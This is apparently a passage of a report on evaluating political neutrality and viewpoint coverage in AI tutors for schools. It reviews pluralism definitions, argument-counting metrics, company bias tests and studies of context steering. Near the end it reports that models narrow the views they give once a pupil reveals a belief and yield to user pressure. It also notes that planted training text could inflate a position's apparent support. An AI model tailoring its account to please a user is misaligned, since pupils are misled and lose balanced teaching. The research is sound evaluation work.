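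That leaves Overton pluralism as the closest match to pluralistic value education, and it depends heavily on which answers count as "reasonable". Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The second condition lets in popular mistakes, so a school that accepts the epistemic criterion, under which a question is open only if reason supports more than one answer, would have to drop it. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn Overton window leads to false balance. They suggest that a model's output could include how much support each answer has, but add that models at the time were poor at this.

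Researchers have since studied the other two forms much more. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works available by mid-October 2026. Only 29 specified both a form of pluralism and the real people whose views would be the standard. Those 29 works contained 38 such combinations, since some had several, and only four concerned Overton pluralism. None of the four looked at a particular country or subgroup, so the review has no evidence on whether models cover the range of views within, say, a religious minority.

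Wu and Bodhwani also show why it matters which population a model is tested against. If 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size favour a policy, a model that swaps the two figures would still correctly report that 50% of the whole population favours it. A tutor could therefore pass a test against national opinion while misrepresenting every community in the school.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on Overton pluralism in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. They asked 1,208 people, chosen to represent the US population, about replies from eight models to 60 questions. Their score is the share of distinct viewpoints that the replies represent, with a maximum of 1.0. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. An automated version of the test had a correlation of 0.88 with the human judgments, so it is a reasonable first check but can't replace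 asking people.

Covering more views does not necessarily make a model seem more neutral. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) notes that in this work the coverage score had a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality. One likely reason is that a bland, centrist reply offends nobody but represents few people. A school has to choose between coverage and apparent neutrality, and coverage seems better for teaching pupils to weigh arguments.

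Developers can train a tutor directly for balance. An earlier system combined a main model with several others that represented particular communities, then used another model to merge the results. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train one small model to give several views by itself, which would be cheaper for a school supplier to run.

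### Would each side call the answer fair?

Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, concludes that true political neutrality is impossible and that developers can only approximate it. One approximation has the advantage that anyone can measure it. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes that a model's answer to a controversial question should meet two conditions:

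1. As many people as possible on each side say that the answer fairly includes their perspective.
2. The same percentage of each side says so.

Stray calls this "maximum equal approval". The survey question is "does it fairly represent your view, among others?", so people can approve of an answer without agreeing with it or preferring it to others.

Suppose a developer has three candidate answers on whether to abolish the monarchy. The first has the approval of 80% of republicans and 30% of monarchists, the second of 35% of each group, and the third of 55% of each. Only the second and third meet the equality condition, and the third wins because its approval is higher.

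Stray bases the rule on equal respect for the people who disagree, whatever the merits of their ideas. He also rejects a model that never changes anyone's mind, because it would have to hide good arguments from people who might find them convincing. His definition therefore suits education better than a ban on persuasion would, since a pupil who reads the best case on each side of a question may well change her mind, and her teacher should be pleased if she does.

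The definition can favor a false reply when one side has its facts wrong. Suppose a student asks whether the measles vaccine causes autism. Large studies have found no link. One reply describes what worried parents believe and why, then explains the studies and says that the belief is false. In a hypothetical survey, 90% of people who trust the vaccine call this reply fair, but only 30% of those who distrust it do. Another reply calls the evidence "mixed", and 45% of each group approves. Maximum equal approval would select the second reply, which is false.

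Stray has a partial answer. He argues that if people on both sides value accuracy, they won't approve a response that leaves out important evidence, so the winning response should also be rigorous. That works when the two sides agree on what counts as evidence, but on vaccines they often don't.

Stray also limits which positions need representation. He thinks a model need not normally include the case for a flat earth. It should do so if the user is a flat-earther, in the hope that the better arguments win, and perhaps for everyone if an important policy depended on the earth's shape. This is good advice for a tutor, because a boy who has watched a dozen flat-earth videos will learn more from a reply that addresses their claims than from one that ignores them. But Stray counts a position as significant if many people hold it or if it has consequences for many people, and a popular falsehood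 can meet that standard.

Stray offers the rule as a default for cases where nobody has more specific knowledge. A school has such knowledge about vaccines. It should therefore first decide whether a question is open, and ask whether each side finds the answer fair only if it is open.

Even there, approval may be low, because people with strong opinions tend to see careful, balanced reporting as hostile to them. Stray suggests that the best available answer on a topic like the war in Gaza might satisfy only 20% of each side. A head teacher who gets angry letters from both sides can't tell from the letters alone whether the tutor was fair.

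Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) have since tested a version of the definition in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, collecting 208,152 evaluations of AI replies from 7,434 people, or 28 each. No school could collect that many for its own tutor. Stray proposes training a model to predict how each side would judge a reply, which would make the test feasible but add the predictor's own errors.

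### Counting arguments

A school with no survey budget can start with a list of the reasonable arguments on a question and two simple measures:

*coverage = arguments the reply gives ÷ arguments on the list*

*gap = the difference between the share of one side's arguments that the reply gives and the share of the other side's*

Suppose the list has ten arguments about voting at 16, five on each side, and the tutor's reply gives four in favour and one against. Coverage is 5/10, or 0.5. The gap is 4/5 minus 1/5, or 0.6. The table compares this reply with others.

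| Arguments for (out of 5) | Arguments against (out of 5) | Coverage | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 (the tutor refuses) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A tutor that refuses to discuss a subject gets a perfect score on the gap, so a school that penalised only the gap would encourage suppliers to build tutors that avoid the subject. The Fairness Doctrine may be a precedent. From 1949, it required licensed American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Many people believe that in practice it led stations to avoid controversy, according to *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay on neutrality in news and AI.

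A reply can also be slanted even if it gives three arguments on each side. It might spend two paragraphs on the reasons for votes at 16, then cover the reasons against in one sentence beginning "Some people worry that". It might rebut every argument on one side and none on the other, or choose the three strongest arguments for one side and the three weakest for the other. Both measures would give the same result in all these cases.

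Equal counts can be the wrong target. If a question has eight good arguments on one side and four on the other, a reply that gives four of each omits half of the first side's arguments and none of the second's, a gap of 0.5. The measures also depend on how finely someone divides the list of arguments. "Sixteen-year-olds work and pay tax" can count as one argument or two, and that choice can change the tutor's score for the same reply.

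### What tests of current models have found

Many older tests asked a model to agree or disagree with political statements. A Danish team did this in February and March 2026 with statements from candidate tests, the questionnaires that help voters compare politicians. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), a press release, reports that the team found chatbots biased and advised against using them for political advice. This kind of test usefully draws on another country's politics instead of America's. But pupils rarely ask a tutor to fill in a questionnaire, and a model that leans one way on a questionnaire might still explain both sides well.

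Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, looked at written explanations instead. They asked eight models neutral questions on 28 topics, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, and requested replies of various lengths. A professional debater had condensed a larger collection of arguments into a list of 243 (127 for and 116 against). Another model recorded whether each of about 6,600 replies asserted each argument, mentioned it only to dismiss it, or left it out. Two people checked samples of its labels, and it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

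No model asserted more than 58.4% of the arguments on average, even when allowed 1,000 words. A school that required 60% coverage would have failed every model. Depending on the model, only 13% to 22% of the arguments appeared reliably at every length from 50 to 200 words. Which arguments a model includes therefore matters most for younger pupils, who need short replies and have the least knowledge to fill the gaps.

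Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan sorted the arguments by whether they favoured personal freedom or social control, and by whether they were economically left-wing or right-wing. All eight models gave more priority and space to arguments for personal freedom and to left-wing ones. On topics about freedom and control, 62.5% of replies opened with an argument for freedom. The models dismissed 9.6% of the opening arguments for control, compared with 2.0% of those for freedom. The economic results come from only nine topics, and Grok 4 was close to even on one of the economic measures.

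Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan did not assess which arguments were sound, so their results do not show that the models should have answered differently. If the case against a policy is weaker, a good explanation might give it less space. The lean is still concerning on questions that a school treats as open, because pupils would learn which side to take from the layout of the answer.

Whether a reply is neutral also depends on what the pupil asked. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, 2026) interviewed senior people from intelligence, foreign policy, journalism, law and other fields, then turned their reasoning into a flowchart that starts by classifying the question. If the user asks for a speech defending the monarchy, a one-sided speech counts as neutral, but a refusal doesn't. If the question contains a false or insulting premise, the reply should correct it without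 overcorrecting. A question about what society should do calls for a balanced answer that doesn't steer the user. The rules also forbid treating a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as equals, and calling a subject "nuanced" before giving only one side.

These rules solve the vaccine problem better than an opinion survey does, and most would also work in a school. The rule on speeches needs changing, because a tutor that writes a pupil's whole speech is doing the pupil's homework, no matter how neutral the tutor is.

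Two experts independently applied the finished rules to about 160 replies. Their agreement was 0.72, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. An automated judge then matched the experts' final verdicts with a score of 0.86 out of 1. The experts agreed less about which way a slanted reply leaned, a harder task with three possible answers. Their agreement there was 0.65, just under the minimum of 0.67 that Goldfarb and colleagues had set.

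A school that uses a chatbot to grade its tutor may need experts to guide the grading. Goldfarb and colleagues tested an AI judge on the quality of a reply's sources. With experts' guidance, the judge agreed well with them about which sources were bad (0.79). When Claude devised its own standards, agreement fell to 0.03, which is close to chance. The researchers did not run this comparison for neutrality, where the difference could be larger or smaller.

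Educators may not want a neutral tutor. In the study of GPT-5.1's teaching preferences, Autenrieth also asked 17 experts whether an AI in education should actively pass on values or stay neutral. Five preferred passing on values, three preferred neutrality, and nine thought both had their place. The model's preferences were clearer. On a scale from −9.65 to +6.62, false balance scored −6.28 and marking the difference between facts and opinions scored +5.15. Both preferences sound sensible, but a model that avoids false balance has to identify it correctly, and it may treat a debate that a school considers open as false balance. Autenrieth ran the study only in German, and its results cannot show how often the model makes that mistake with pupils.

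### When companies test their own models

Anthropic aims for Claude to treat opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of this that uses pairs of prompts from opposing sides. For example, one prompt might ask for an essay in favour of stricter gun laws and the other for an essay against them. A grader model then compares the two responses. AiNews' *Anthropic releases new evaluation showing Claude's political even-handedness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than GPT-5 and Llama 4, and about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

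An even-handedness score depends partly on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude's grades with those of a GPT model. Claude marked some pairs of essays as uneven because one essay was clearer or more persuasive, even though both were helpful. Anthropic thinks the two graders weigh parts of the same instructions differently. A school that asks for an even-handedness score should therefore also ask which model did the grading.

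OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports that the company's GPT-5 models showed 30% less bias than their predecessors, and estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show any sign of political bias. Most ChatGPT replies concern recipes, code, travel and other subjects where bias would hardly arise. If one reply in a hundred touched on politics, 0.01% of all replies would be 1% of the political ones, and a tutor used for history and civics would get political questions far more often than that.

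Both companies deserve credit for publishing their methods, and Anthropic has released its test for others to run, but both have a commercial interest in the results. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised its results while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". All these scores are for models from 2025, and a school's supplier may have changed models several times since.

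### Testing the tutor that pupils use

The system prompt and textbook chapters that a school adds can move its tutor a long way from the model that a laboratory tested.

In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) measured how supplied arguments affect which side a model chooses on a disputed issue. They took 107 issues and over a thousand written arguments from the Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. Models chose a side after receiving no arguments, arguments from one side only, three from one side and one from the other, or equal numbers from each. They tested five models on all the issues and another four on the ten that had most divided the first five.

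Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers on whether to take down historic statues were evenly split when it was given no arguments. All its answers supported removal when it was given only arguments in favour, and 97.2% opposed removal when it was given only arguments against. Llama 3.1 405B's answers were all critical of the Affordable Care Act, an American health insurance law, when it was given only criticisms of the law. When Triedman and Shmatikov added a single argument in the law's defence, critical answers fell to 6.7%.

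These models are now old, and newer ones may hold their positions better. The experiment also made the models choose a side, whereas a tutor could describe both. Still, the results suggest that a tutor given a single patriotic history textbook will probably adopt its views, and that adding a second book with a different view could help a lot. Refusals can also be fragile. Claude Opus 4 declined to take a side on gun control 83.3% of the time, but stopped declining once the prompt contained any arguments, even balanced ones. A school that relied on such refusals could unintentionally end them by uploading course readings.

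The system prompt can have a similar effect. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) found that leading models follow instructions to adopt a political position, including authoritarian ones. The paper recommends that developers disclose their models' default positions and how far the models can be steered from them. A school should therefore run any test on the finished tutor, with its prompt and texts in place, and repeat it whenever the supplier changes the prompt, the texts or the model.

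### Lists, languages and long conversations

Every test of balance needs someone to decide which views are reasonable. A debater did this for the study of argument salience, Britannica's editors did it for MillStone, and a panel of experts did it for the neutrality flowchart. Goldfarb and colleagues admit that they don't know whether another equally qualified panel would have set different standards. Stray leaves more of the decision to survey data, but someone still has to divide the public into sides, and he thinks only three to five groups are practical. He notes that an adversary could make a position look more widely held than it is by planting text in the training data. State media may already have this effect unintentionally, given how much state media content Waight and colleagues found in Chinese web text.

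Leaving the list to a model would not solve the problem. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a test of how well models handle multiple perspectives, found that models tend to overestimate how many viewpoints a text contains. A tutor that made the same argument in three ways might get credit for three arguments. Checking a reply against a fixed, published list is more reliable, and it lets a parent or a religious group point out what is missing. A school authority could also have a second team write its own list without seeing the first. If the tutor's scores change much between the two lists, they depend more on the choice of list than on the tutor.

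A tutor may also reason differently in different languages. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, had 14 models play a teacher facing 88 moral dilemmas in English and in Chinese. Nine experts placed each reply at one of three levels, based on Kohlberg's theory of moral development. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 2.00 in English and 2.93 in Chinese, while GPT-4.1 scored slightly lower in Chinese than in English. People can reasonably reject Kohlberg's ranking, but a difference as large as DeepSeek-V3's means a pupil could get a different kind of moral reasoning by changing language. The argument salience study and MillStone both used only English. A school whose pupils speak five languages at home would need its list of arguments in all five, and people who can judge the replies in each.

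The largest gap in the evidence is that the salience study and the expert flowchart both evaluate one reply to one question, while a pupil may talk to the same tutor for years. A tutor that teaches by asking questions might give no arguments in its first reply but cover all of them by the twentieth, so a test of single replies would fail it unfairly. A tutor could also start out balanced and become less so as it learns what the pupil thinks.

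*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models cover a narrower range of views once a user reveals her belief. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) reports related problems in two leading models when users pressure them, and argues that a model can look pluralistic across a population but fail to be so in individual conversations. A pupil who mentions in September that her family supports the monarchy might hear fewer arguments against it by June, even if neither the school nor the supplier instructed the tutor to do this.

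Researchers could test for this with two scripted pupils who send a tutor the same forty messages, except that one pupil also mentions a political opinion early on. Both would end by asking for the arguments on that subject, and any consistent difference in coverage or gap would show that the tutor had adapted its account to suit the pupil's opinion. Scripts can't reproduce how a tired twelve-year-old types, so someone would eventually have to score real conversations as well. Those conversations contain children's private thoughts about religion, politics and their families, which is a good reason to restrict access to them.
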